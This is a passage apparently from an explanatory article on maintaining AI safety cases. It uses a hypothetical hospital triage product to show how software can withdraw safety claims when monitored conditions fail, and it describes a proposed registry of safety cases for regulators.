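In the triage example, the software would store the nurses' monthly score next to the second condition. If the score fell from 80 to 60 per cent, the rate would be 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.008, or one urgent patient in 125. The software would mark the condition as false and every claim that depends on it as unsupported, including the claim of one in 250. It could also take an action the hospital had agreed to beforehand, such as hiding the suggestion until the nurse has entered her own rating.

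Software can withdraw a claim in this way, but somebody still has to run new tests or retrain the nurses to restore it. Cârlan and colleagues call the process semi-automated, and they demonstrated it on a case about a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, not on a hospital product. Like other indicators in service, the software detects only what somebody decided to measure. For example, the triage company's log wouldn't show a change to the filters around version 1, though a nightly set of test patients might reveal it.

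Lee and colleagues also propose a registry where approved safety cases are available to regulators and auditors. If the registry recorded each product's conditions and one hospital discovered that its nurses had stopped catching errors, a regulator could find the other hospitals that depend on nurses to catch errors and ask them to repeat the test.
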